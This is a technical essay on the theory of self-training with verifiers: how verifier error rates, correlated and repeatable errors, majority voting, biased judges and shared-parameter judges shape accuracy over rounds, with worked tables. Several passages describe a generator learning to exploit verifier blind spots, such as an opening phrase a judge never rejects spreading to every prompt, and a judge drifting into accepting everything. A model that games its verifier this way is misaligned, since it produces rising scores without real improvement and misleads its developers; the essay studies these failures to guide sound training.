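With a yes/no verifier, the pass rate settles at 1 − a × (1 − Z_real), where a is the share of real data in the mix and Z_real is the share of the real data that the verifier would accept. With 20% real data, of which 90% would pass, the result is 98%. Mixing in real data lowers the pass rate slightly, but it removes the two most limiting properties of the pure loop. The proportions among accepted outputs move towards those of the real data each round instead of staying where the first generator put them, and an output whose probability had dropped to zero can come back if the real data contain it. Unlike ReST-EM, ReST has this protection, because its mix includes human data.

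When real data is mixed into training and outputs are chosen from K candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up above its level in the real data, and that the model stays within a fixed distance of that data. The distance bound requires the chosen outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training set. With four candidates, more than three quarters of the set must be real data, which is far more than most self-training runs use. On CIFAR-10, a smaller share of real data was enough in practice. With a third of the data generated and filtered by confidence, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average score rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues didn't show that this mixed loop converges. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that it converges to a fixed point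 when the number of candidates is unlimited, even if the people choosing have different tastes.

Filtering for several objectives can preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to filtering for a single objective and studies retraining with several. In the simplest case, half of the training data comes from a filter that accepts only style A and half from one that accepts only style B. After one ideal round of retraining, each style has half the probability, whatever its share was before, and this balance is stable.

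All of these results require the standard to stay fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets people's preferences shift in response to what the model shows them. The loop can then settle somewhere other than where the original preferences would have led, and real data anchor both the model and the people judging it.

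## What verifier errors do over many rounds, in theory

The update rule covers whole distributions of outputs, but the main question about a faulty verifier concerns a single number, the generator's accuracy. Let a be the probability of a correct output to one prompt. Suppose the verifier accepts each correct output with probability TPR, its true-positive rate, and each incorrect one with probability FPR, its false-positive rate. After an ideal round, the new accuracy equals the precision of the accepted set:

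a_new = a × TPR / [a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR]

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, a/(1 − a), because the denominator cancels:

**odds after the round = odds before the round × TPR/FPR**

This is Bayes' rule, with the verifier's acceptance as the evidence. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by the ratio of the two rates. A lenient verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones triples the odds. A strict verifier that accepts 30% and 10% also triples them, but filling a training set of the same size takes three times as many samples.

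### Fresh errors and repeatable errors

Suppose the generator starts at 10% accuracy and the verifier accepts correct outputs at a rate of 0.9 and incorrect ones at a rate of 0.3. One round raises the odds of a correct output from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, or 25% accuracy. The effect of further rounds depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes.

Fresh errors are mistakes that the verifier makes independently each time it judges an output, as a judge with randomly sampled verdicts might. An incorrect answer that passed in round 1 still has only a 30% chance of passing in round 2, so the odds of a correct answer triple again. Accuracy rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over four rounds and keeps approaching 100%.

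A fixed verifier's errors are repeatable, so the ideal loop stops changing after one round. Accuracy then stays at 25% however many rounds follow, because a second check adds no information to the first.

Many real verifiers are closer to the repeatable case. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. Errors can also be correlated across different outputs. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, drew eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on answers to the same problem. At that correlation, eight verdicts average out errors only as well as 1.7 independent ones would. The correlation was strong for answers with fractions or square roots and almost absent for answers with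 units. Some of it may reflect problem difficulty, which Xin did not separate out.

### One wrong output that always passes

So far, every incorrect output has had the same chance of passing. Now suppose that one incorrect output, with a starting probability of 1%, always passes, perhaps because it opens with a phrase that a judge never rejects. The other incorrect outputs still pass 30% of the time, correct ones pass 90% of the time, and errors are fresh. The table shows accuracy in all three cases. The last column gives the false-positive rate in the third case, measured on the model's outputs at that stage.

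| Round | Fresh errors | Repeatable errors | Fresh errors, one wrong output always passes | False-positive rate in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 47% | 38% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% | 79% | 71% |
| 6 | 99% | 25% | 83% | 96% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 25% | 78% | 100% |
| 22 | over 99.9% | 25% | 49.6% | 100% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 25% | 30% | 100% |

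A developer who audited this verifier before training would find a false-positive rate of 31% instead of 30% and could not predict the decline from that number. The loop works well for six rounds because it removes the ordinary mistakes. By then, most of the remaining errors are the wrong output that always passes. The ratio of that output to correct outputs grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, so accuracy falls towards zero.

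With fresh errors, the graded update rule applies, and each output's score is its chance of acceptance. Over many rounds, the outputs with the highest chance become the most common, whether or not they are correct. Good average rates are therefore not enough, because the correct outputs must also pass more often than the incorrect output most likely to be accepted. Making that incorrect output rarer at the start only delays its rise. With a starting probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, it would overtake the correct outputs in round 66 instead of round 22, though in a real run it might never be sampled.

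Accuracy rises in a round exactly when the true-positive rate exceeds that round's false-positive rate. In the example, the false-positive rate passes 90% at round 6, when accuracy peaks. A developer with some trusted labels could detect when accuracy starts to fall by remeasuring both rates on each new model's outputs.

Repeatable errors do less damage here. If the verifier always gave the same output the same verdict, the bad output would rise from 1% to 2.7% in the first round and stay there, with accuracy stuck just below 25%.

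### The Youden threshold

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether verifier errors change only the speed of reinforcement learning or also its final result. They analyse GRPO, a widely used algorithm that draws a group of outputs for each prompt and scores each one 1 or 0. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

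The analysis treats a prompt as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. Each option, or arm, is a recurring way of reasoning about the problem and is either right or wrong. The verifier errs independently on each check, with the same probability for every wrong arm.

Let p be the total probability of the wrong arms. Correct outputs score TPR on average and wrong ones score FPR, so their average advantages differ by J/σ, where J is Youden's J and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. A training step lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ. Converting log-odds back to probability brings in a second factor of p(1 − p). With one right arm, one wrong arm and a learning rate η, the result is

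dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the model drifts at random, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over. With several arms on each side, the equation gains another positive factor, which changes the speed but not the direction. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model also moved in the predicted directions.

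As long as J is positive, noise in this model affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J doubles the number of steps, though only approximately, because σ changes too. At J = 0.3 and an accuracy of 12.8%, where their experiments began, the equation makes learning 2.3 times as fast if all errors are false negatives as it does if all are false positives. Near perfect accuracy, false negatives are more harmful. The remaining error shrinks like 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only like 1/t if it sometimes does. In their experiments, false positives were more harmful. Rad and colleagues take this as support for the late-stage rates, but it contradicts those rates and instead fits the equation's early-stage behaviour.

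The claim about where training ends up fails if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it does in many runs. The share of wrong answers then settles at the level where the reward and the penalty balance, and this level is higher when J is lower. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, names this penalty and a limited training budget as two reasons why random errors can reduce final accuracy in practice.

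### How far the threshold carries over to filtered fine-tuning

Both methods improve, stall or decline under the same conditions, because TPR/FPR is greater than 1 exactly when TPR − FPR is greater than 0.

The speed does not carry over, because filtering depends on the ratio of the rates and GRPO on their difference. Two verifiers can both have J = 0.3 and still improve accuracy at different speeds under filtering. If the first accepts every correct output and 70% of incorrect ones, it multiplies the odds by 1.43 per round. If the second accepts 35% and 5%, it multiplies them by 7. Starting from 10% accuracy, the first needs 13 ideal rounds to exceed 90% and the second needs three. However, the second accepts only 8% of samples in the first round, compared with 73% for the first, so it needs many samples and will leave more hard prompts with no accepted output. Gupta and Joshi list whether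 developers should prioritize precision or J as an open disagreement. By the odds rule, precision matters more for filtered fine-tuning with plenty of samples.

Ideal filtering keeps the proportions of accepted outputs fixed, while GRPO in Rad and colleagues' model concentrates on the correct arm that was most probable at the start. If errors are repeatable, the same equations apply with "accepted" in place of "correct", so GRPO should converge on the accepted solution that was most common at first. In the bakery example, that solution is 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15. GRPO would eliminate the faulty 9 + 6 = 15, whereas filtering would leave it at 20%. If the faulty solution had been the most common at first, GRPO would have converged on it instead.

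### A biased verifier pulls the model towards its own view

Verifiers can also err in a consistent direction, such as preferring answers that are slightly too long. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this case in linear regression, where a number y is a weighted sum of inputs x plus random noise:

y = x · θ* + noise

The generator is an estimate of the true weights θ*, first fitted to a small set of real data. In each round it produces new values of y for chosen inputs x, the verifier filters them, and a new fit to the accepted values replaces the old estimate. The verifier has its own weights θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. It accepts values of y that lie within a set tolerance of x · θ_c. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias.

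One round involves a trade-off between bias and variance. An estimate from little real data is off by a random amount, and filtering shrinks this random error but shifts the estimate towards θ_c. With an unbiased verifier, the squared error in one direction of the weights, in units of the noise variance, changes from 1/μ² to approximately

m²/μ² + m/n

Here μ² measures how much information the real data contain about that direction, n is the number of accepted samples, and m is a number below 1 that depends on the filter. The first term is what remains of the original error, and the second is new sampling noise. If m = 0.8 and μ² = 100, the round reduces the error only if n is greater than 222. A biased verifier adds error that no number of samples can remove.

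Over many rounds, the estimate converges to θ_c, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. When the generator's values tend to be higher than the verifier's, the filter removes more high values than low ones, so the next estimate is lower. Once the two agree, the filter removes high and low values equally, and the estimate stops changing. A stricter tolerance speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

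Suppose a single weight has a true value of 0. The verifier's centre is at 0.5, the generator's estimate starts at −1, and each round moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the verifier's centre. The estimate goes to −0.70, −0.46, −0.27, −0.11 and then 0.01, so it is almost exactly right after five rounds. It then keeps moving towards the verifier's centre and reaches 0.48 by round 20. The error approaches the verifier's bias of 0.5, so the whole process helps only if the generator's initial error is larger than that bias, and it makes a more accurate generator worse.

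The verdicts in this model are perfectly repeatable, yet the loop doesn't stop after one round as it did at 25% in the earlier example. The generator here is a regression model, which cannot represent a distribution with its tails cut off, so each new fit restores the tails and the filter removes them again. Language models can represent far more distributions, but they don't reproduce an accepted set exactly either. Their behavior probably falls between these two examples, with most of the effect in the first few rounds and a slower drift afterwards.

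Yi and colleagues confirmed the convergence to θ_c in a 60-round simulation and then tested two neural networks. The first generated handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images from the MNIST collection. A separate network, the verifier, estimated how likely each generated image was to be real, and the loop kept the top 10% for each digit. Over 40 rounds with a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the generator's FID, a measure of distance from real images, fell to 21.17. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. Without a filter, quality declined severely. The extra information came from the verifier, which had seen 120 times as many real images as the generator. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued early or declined, as the theory predicts for a biased verifier.

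The second test used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarize news articles. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned it on an eighth of the XSUM dataset. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written references. Scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. But the verifier used the same word-overlap score as the final test, so it had no bias relative to that test. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a good filter helps a language model, but does not test the drift towards a biased verifier.

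### Evaluators who disagree

When several people do the filtering, there may be no single centre to converge to. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* adds differences in taste to Ferbach and colleagues' model, in which people pick one of several candidates. With many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of output y by a factor proportional to

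Q(y) = average over people of e^(score of y)

The loop converges on the outputs with the highest Q, which need not have the highest average score. Suppose everyone gives output A a score of 1, while half give output B a 2 and half give it −1. B has a lower average score than A, 0.5, but a higher Q, 3.88 against 2.72. If the two start equally likely, B has 97% of the probability after ten rounds.

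This result assumes that tastes vary independently between candidates, as if a different person scored each one. If a single person compares all the candidates in a batch, the average is over that person's choices instead, and the loop in the same example settles at about 71% A and 29% B. Disagreement can therefore preserve or destroy variety, depending on how the developer collects the choices.

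The paper also proves that in a loop without reference data, an arbitrarily small error in the scores can move all of the final probability to different outputs, if those outputs score close enough to the top. This matters less over a few rounds. For example, if two equally likely outputs differ by 0.01 in score, the higher-scoring one takes 220 rounds to reach 90% probability. Adding enough reference data removes this sensitivity. With two candidates per choice and 75% reference data, score errors of up to 0.1 cannot shift more than 2.5% of the probability.

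In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study two parties who filter a model's outputs in turn, first the model's owner and then the public. If some outputs are the top choice of both, only those survive. If there are none, they prove that the owner controls the result and the public only selects among the owner's favourites. They also prove that such a loop cannot simultaneously keep each side's separate favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting model.

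The owner's control depends on a simplification in which each new model copies the owner's selection alone. If both filters shaped the training data in every round and there were many candidates, the update rule would add the two scores:

pₜ(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(t × [owner's score + public's score])

The order of filtering would then make no difference, and an output that both sides ranked second could win.

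### Assumptions that fail for language models

The odds rule and the Youden threshold describe the verifier by two average rates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if they depend only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if they also depend on the prompt or on other features of the output. The two rates stay constant if errors are random, but can change during training if errors are systematic, because the generator can learn to produce more of the outputs that the verifier misjudges. In the paper's arithmetic tests, accuracy could collapse even when the initial false-positive rate was very low.

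The rates can also worsen as the generator improves, because the generator's mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% with stronger generators. If its true-positive rate had stayed at 90%, the factor multiplying the odds would have dropped from 2.8 to 1.1.

The formulas also ignore that all prompts share parameters. Sharing can make repeatable errors less harmful. If a test suite accepts unrelated wrong programs on different tasks, those programs have little in common, while the correct ones share sound methods. Training on all of them together may then reinforce the methods and average out the errors. Sharing makes errors more harmful when they follow a pattern. If a generator learns from a few prompts that a certain opening always passes, it can use that opening on every prompt, including those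 where it was previously too rare to be sampled. The ideal rule would have kept the opening rare on those prompts. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of errors that the generator can learn to exploit the largest gap in the field.

Yi and colleagues' result assumes a single true set of weights, which they acknowledge may have no counterpart in natural language. A news article, for example, has many good summaries, so a verifier can be biased by favouring one kind of good summary as well as by accepting bad ones.

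Finally, the verifier may change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* studies a loop in which people's tastes follow the model's outputs. If no real data enter this loop, any single output can become a stable end point. If the model and the preferences both start with a strong enough bias towards one output, the probability of all the others shrinks geometrically, and faster when people choose from more candidates. A judge that developers keep retraining on the generator's outputs might drift in a similar way.

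## What independence of the verifier means, in theory

A more general formula than the odds rule covers graded scores as well as yes/no verdicts and shows which kind of independence a round of training depends on.

### The gain from one ideal round

Let r(y) be the true quality of an output and w(y) the weight the verifier gives it, which can be a verdict, a score or a chance of acceptance. After an ideal round, y has probability p(y)w(y)/mean(w). The new average quality is therefore mean(w × r)/mean(w). Subtracting the old average, mean(r), leaves

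gain = [mean(w × r) − mean(w) × mean(r)] / mean(w)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of w and r, so

**gain in average quality = Cov(w, r) / mean(w)**

The means and the covariance are taken over the generator's own outputs for the prompt. The covariance is positive when outputs with above-average weight tend to have above-average quality. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this gain the generation-verification gap, and a later section reports measurements of it.

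Biologists know the formula as part of the Price equation, which *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) applies to evolving populations. In that setting, w is an organism's fitness and r is a trait such as eye colour. The full equation has a second term for changes that mutations introduce between parent and offspring. In self-training, the corresponding term covers any changes fine-tuning makes beyond copying the accepted set, which are absent in an ideal round.

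Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found the same structure in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, where users pick the best of several candidates. In their version, a share φ of the users picks by some other score s instead of the true score r. With many candidates, the average of e^r changes in one round by

(1 − φ) × Var(e^r)/mean(e^r) + φ × Cov(e^r, e^s)/mean(e^s)

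If everyone picks by r, only the first term remains, and it is never negative. If s tends to be high where r is low, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. Wei and Zhang show that mixing in real data does not restore the guarantee in that case.

For yes/no verdicts, let r be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let a be the generator's accuracy. The covariance is then a(1 − a) × J, where J is Youden's J, and

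gain = a(1 − a) × J / (acceptance rate)

In the earlier example, with 10% accuracy and acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the gain is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6/0.36, or 15 points, as before. The gain has the same sign as J, as Rad and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

The covariance depends on the outputs of one particular generator. A benchmark for verifiers usually contains solutions from many sources, so a verifier can score well on it and still miss the mistakes this generator makes. This can happen even if the generator is right half the time and half the benchmark's solutions are correct.

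| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct solutions | 95% | 80% |
| Accepts wrong solutions in the benchmark | 10% | 30% |
| Accepts this generator's wrong solutions | 70% | 30% |
| Benchmark accuracy | 92.5% | 75% |
| Generator's accuracy after one ideal round | 58% | 73% |

Verifier B is much worse on the benchmark and gives three times the gain.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models as both solvers and verifiers. They define "verifier gain" as precision minus the solver's accuracy, which for yes/no verdicts equals the formula above. To test it, they paired 12 models with one another and sampled each solver up to ten times, stopping when the verifier accepted a solution. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three. Verifier accuracy did not reliably predict the measured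 gains. Stronger models were more accurate verifiers overall, but they also tended to accept more of the wrong solutions that they or closely related models had written.

Such a gain can be misleading when computed over a whole dataset at once. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, in equal numbers, and a verifier accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. The verifier's verdicts are 90% accurate, and its precision exceeds the generator's accuracy by 40 points. But it gives all answers to the same question the same verdict, so the covariance is zero for every prompt and an ideal round does not improve the generator.

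Other measurements confirm that a verifier's error rates depend on whose work it checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and all three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six verifiers only on wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, even after the paper adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were.

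The covariance, like the two error rates, can change as the generator changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward by its correlation with the true reward under a starting model, and notes that this correlation can break down once training optimizes the proxy. To counter this, it penalizes moving away from the starting model, with a penalty that can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

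### Majority voting when the popular answer is wrong

Suppose 40% of the generator's answers to a question are correct, 45% share one wrong answer, and the remaining 15% are scattered over many other wrong answers. A vote over a very large sample accepts only the shared wrong answer. The true-positive rate is then 0, the false-positive rate is 45/60 or 0.75, and J is −0.75. The gain is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.75)/0.45 = −0.4, so one ideal round reduces accuracy from 40% to zero.

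A smaller sample does less harm here, because chance sometimes puts the correct answer ahead. The correct answer wins about 38% of majority votes with 32 samples, 29% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The first is sampling noise, which the paper proves shrinks exponentially with the number of samples when there are two possible answers. The second is a wrong majority in the model's distribution, which more samples cannot correct. Without outside supervision, it is generally impossible to tell which questions have this second problem, because a large wrong majority looks just like a large correct one.

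Voting can still raise average accuracy over many questions. Suppose the correct answer leads by 45% to 40% on seven questions out of ten and trails by 40% to 45% on the other three. Average accuracy starts at 43.5%, and one ideal round with large samples raises it to 70%, the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Accuracy stays there because the model now gives the same answer to a given question every time.

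*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same lock-in during reinforcement learning, where rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the next vote. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so the vote is least reliable on the problems where the model has most to learn.

### What the data-processing inequality forbids

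The usual argument that self-training needs an outside source starts with imitation. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, observe that a model trained to match its own outputs is already at an optimum of that objective. This is the update rule with a verifier that accepts every output. Something else must determine the direction of any change. They argue that if the same model family supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a rising score may only show that the system has become more self-consistent.

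The data-processing inequality makes part of this argument exact. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be the true answers to a set of questions, Y the original generator together with the prompts, and Z the model after any number of self-verified rounds. Everything in that loop, including samples, votes and new parameters, comes from Y and from random numbers that have nothing to do with X. The final model therefore cannot contain more information about the answers than the original generator and the prompts did.

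This limit is strict for facts that the model never learned. If the question is which of four candidates won a recent local election, and neither the model nor the prompt contains any information about the answer, then no amount of voting or self-criticism raises expected accuracy above 25%. One ideal round with an answer key raises it to 100%. The inequality does not limit training with the key because the key's verdicts depend directly on X, though each yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information.

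Accuracy can still rise without violating the inequality, because accuracy and information are different. If a model gets every yes/no question wrong, its outputs contain complete information about the answers. Reversing them raises accuracy from 0 to 100% and requires only one bit of outside knowledge, which is that the outputs need reversing.

The inequality also does not determine how much of the available information a model can use. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of n positions, exactly one of which is marked. The complete list determines the marked position, but a learner that can inspect only half of 1,024 positions obtains 5.5 of the 10 bits on average. More computation lets the learner use more of the information without adding any. A well-posed mathematics problem already determines its answer, so the prompt contains all the information needed, and the inequality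 sets no useful limit on what self-training could achieve in mathematics.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that classical information theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power. Taken at face value, the theory suggests that synthetic data are worthless and that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games without human data, learned almost nothing. They propose measuring the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract, which can grow through computation alone. AlphaZero is good evidence that generated data can be valuable, but weaker evidence for self-verification, because the rules of the game determined the winner.

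An external verifier does not guarantee improvement, because the information it supplies reflects its own judgments, which may be biased, as in the regression loop that Yi and colleagues analysed.

### The case for self-verification: sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot create information. But they argue that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to reach by sampling, and that self-training makes it easier to reach. They call this process sharpening, which means shifting a model towards the responses it is most certain about.

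In their main analysis, the self-verifier scores a whole response by its log-probability under the original model:

r_self(y | x) = log p₀(y | x)

This score is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest score can be extremely hard, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, may miss it. Suppose a response starts with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 20%. After B there is only one continuation, so that full response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends up with a 20% response. The theory shows that greedy decoding is certain to find the best response once that response has a probability above one half, so sharpening only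 has to raise its probability past that threshold.

The fine-tuning version draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest log-probability and trains on it. It can only work if the best response turns up in the sample. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this requirement by a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p₀(most likely response | x)

If the most likely response has a probability of 10% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 505, almost entirely because of the prompts at 0.1%.

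Their first theorem is a lower limit on the cost. Consider any algorithm that can only sample from the original model and look up the probabilities of those samples. To succeed on all but a share ε of prompts, it needs in the worst case a number of samples that grows at least as fast as

C × log|Π| / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Here |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. The second theorem shows that the fine-tuning version needs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on how much probability the best response must end up with. In this sense the method is optimal, provided that the network can represent the distribution of the selected responses. A variant that varies the number of samples from prompt to prompt does better, with a cost proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

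Huang, Block and colleagues also analyse a reinforcement-learning version that avoids the coverage condition through exploration, with a bonus for trying responses unlike those seen so far. The algorithm can look up the original model's probability for responses that the model would almost never produce. If probabilities follow a simple pattern across responses, the algorithm can learn the pattern and use it to find the best response. For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to a constant for each prompt, the number of samples needed grows only as a power of d, while the fine-tuning version can need exponentially many. The guarantee requires the best response to be clearly more likely than the runner-up. They call the example stylized because anyone who knew the parameters of such a model could sharpen it by multiplying them by a constant.

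These theorems all concern reaching the most likely response. It is an assumption that this response is also good, or, in terms of the covariance formula, that log-probability and quality have a positive covariance. The paper's experiments partly support this assumption. Choosing the most likely of up to 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but did not always beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised accuracy over greedy decoding by 2% to 19% in relative terms on four combinations, which were picked because they looked promising and were scored at their best checkpoint. In the failures, either the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be informative, or the score favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning.

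He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the idea to other rewards that a model derives from itself, including majority votes and several measures of confidence. They conclude that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps if its confident answers are correct and entrenches its errors if those answers are wrong.

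### When the verifier changes with the generator

So far the self-verifier's scores have come from the original model. Many systems let the judge learn as well, or use the same network for both jobs. Training can then raise the average score in two ways:

change in average score = Σ (change in p) × w + Σ p × (change in w)

The first sum moves the generator towards outputs that already score well. The second raises the scores of outputs that the generator already produces, so the average score can go up without the outputs improving.

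*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the extreme case, in which the verifier accepts everything, "always-yes collapse". The verifier's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect responses are then both 1, so J is 0 and the loop has no signal left, even though the measured reward is at its maximum. The paper adds that a model used as both generator and verifier is likely to be overconfident about the responses it finds easiest to produce, so calibration on a separate test set is not enough. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) distinguishes this drift through shared parameters from self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs.

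Such a loop can reinforce its own answers even if it never becomes lenient. Take the question from the voting example, with the scattered 15% spread evenly over 15 answers. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer if it matches one fresh sample from a second model, which is either a frozen copy of the original generator or the current generator. By the graded update rule, an answer's probability after t rounds is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power t + 1 with the frozen copy, or 2ᵗ with the current generator.

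| Round | Accuracy, frozen copy | Accuracy, current model | Acceptance rate, current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 38% | 53% |
| 3 | 38% | 28% | 60% |
| 4 | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| 5 | 33% | 2% | 96% |

Accuracy rises at first, as the scattered answers disappear, and then falls as the popular wrong answer takes over. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that rate would think the model was steadily improving. If the correct answer had started with 45%, the same loop would have reached 98% accuracy. Letting the verifier change during training speeds up the shift toward whichever answer the starting distribution favours.

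A verifier that changes during training can still be tied to outside data. In *V₁* (2026), one model learns both to write programs and to judge them. Real test cases determine the reward for both tasks, so accepting every program is a poor strategy. The model could still give every program a middling score, or write empty programs that are easy to reject correctly. To discourage middling scores, the training rewards only scores close to 0 or 1.

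*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) attributes improvement to the gap between a model's ability to judge solutions and its ability to produce them. In its equations, the model's final ability depends mainly on the total amount of external data, not on when the data arrive. The equations fit training curves closely, but the prediction about timing depends on a built-in assumption about the effect of external data.

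### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across developers.

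These figures imply a false-positive rate for a verifier that answers the question itself and accepts matching answers. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, it accepts 30% of the generator's mistakes at 60% agreement and 17% at chance-level agreement. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, as expected.

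Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given.

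*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that, on 568 questions, the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because an unforeseeable event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Choosing a verifier from a different model family is the standard precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined what it achieves by having pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same fixed claims. If the two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a false claim at the rate

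e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁)] × √[e₂(1 − e₂)]

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors are independent, the second would accept 20% of the first one's mistakes. That share rises to 41% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 49% at 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations across and within model families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Halving the second model's error rate at a correlation of 0.36 would lower the share to 32%, a bigger improvement than switching to a model from another family. In their data, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate was higher for pairs from different families.

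Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for verifiers from other families. Their verifiers read the generator's complete solutions and accepted more wrong ones when these resembled the verifier's own. A model may be persuaded by an argument like its own, which cannot happen when two models judge a bare claim separately. Self-training is closer to Lu and colleagues' setup, so using a different family probably helps more there than Gorbett and colleagues' figures suggest, though a more accurate verifier may help even more.

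### Which kind of independence is necessary

The covariance formula requires only one of the three kinds of independence, independence of errors, and only a limited amount of it. The verifier may share many of the generator's mistakes, as long as it accepts this generator's correct outputs more often than its incorrect ones on the same prompt. A self-verifier can meet this condition, as it does in the sharpening theory when the most likely response is good.

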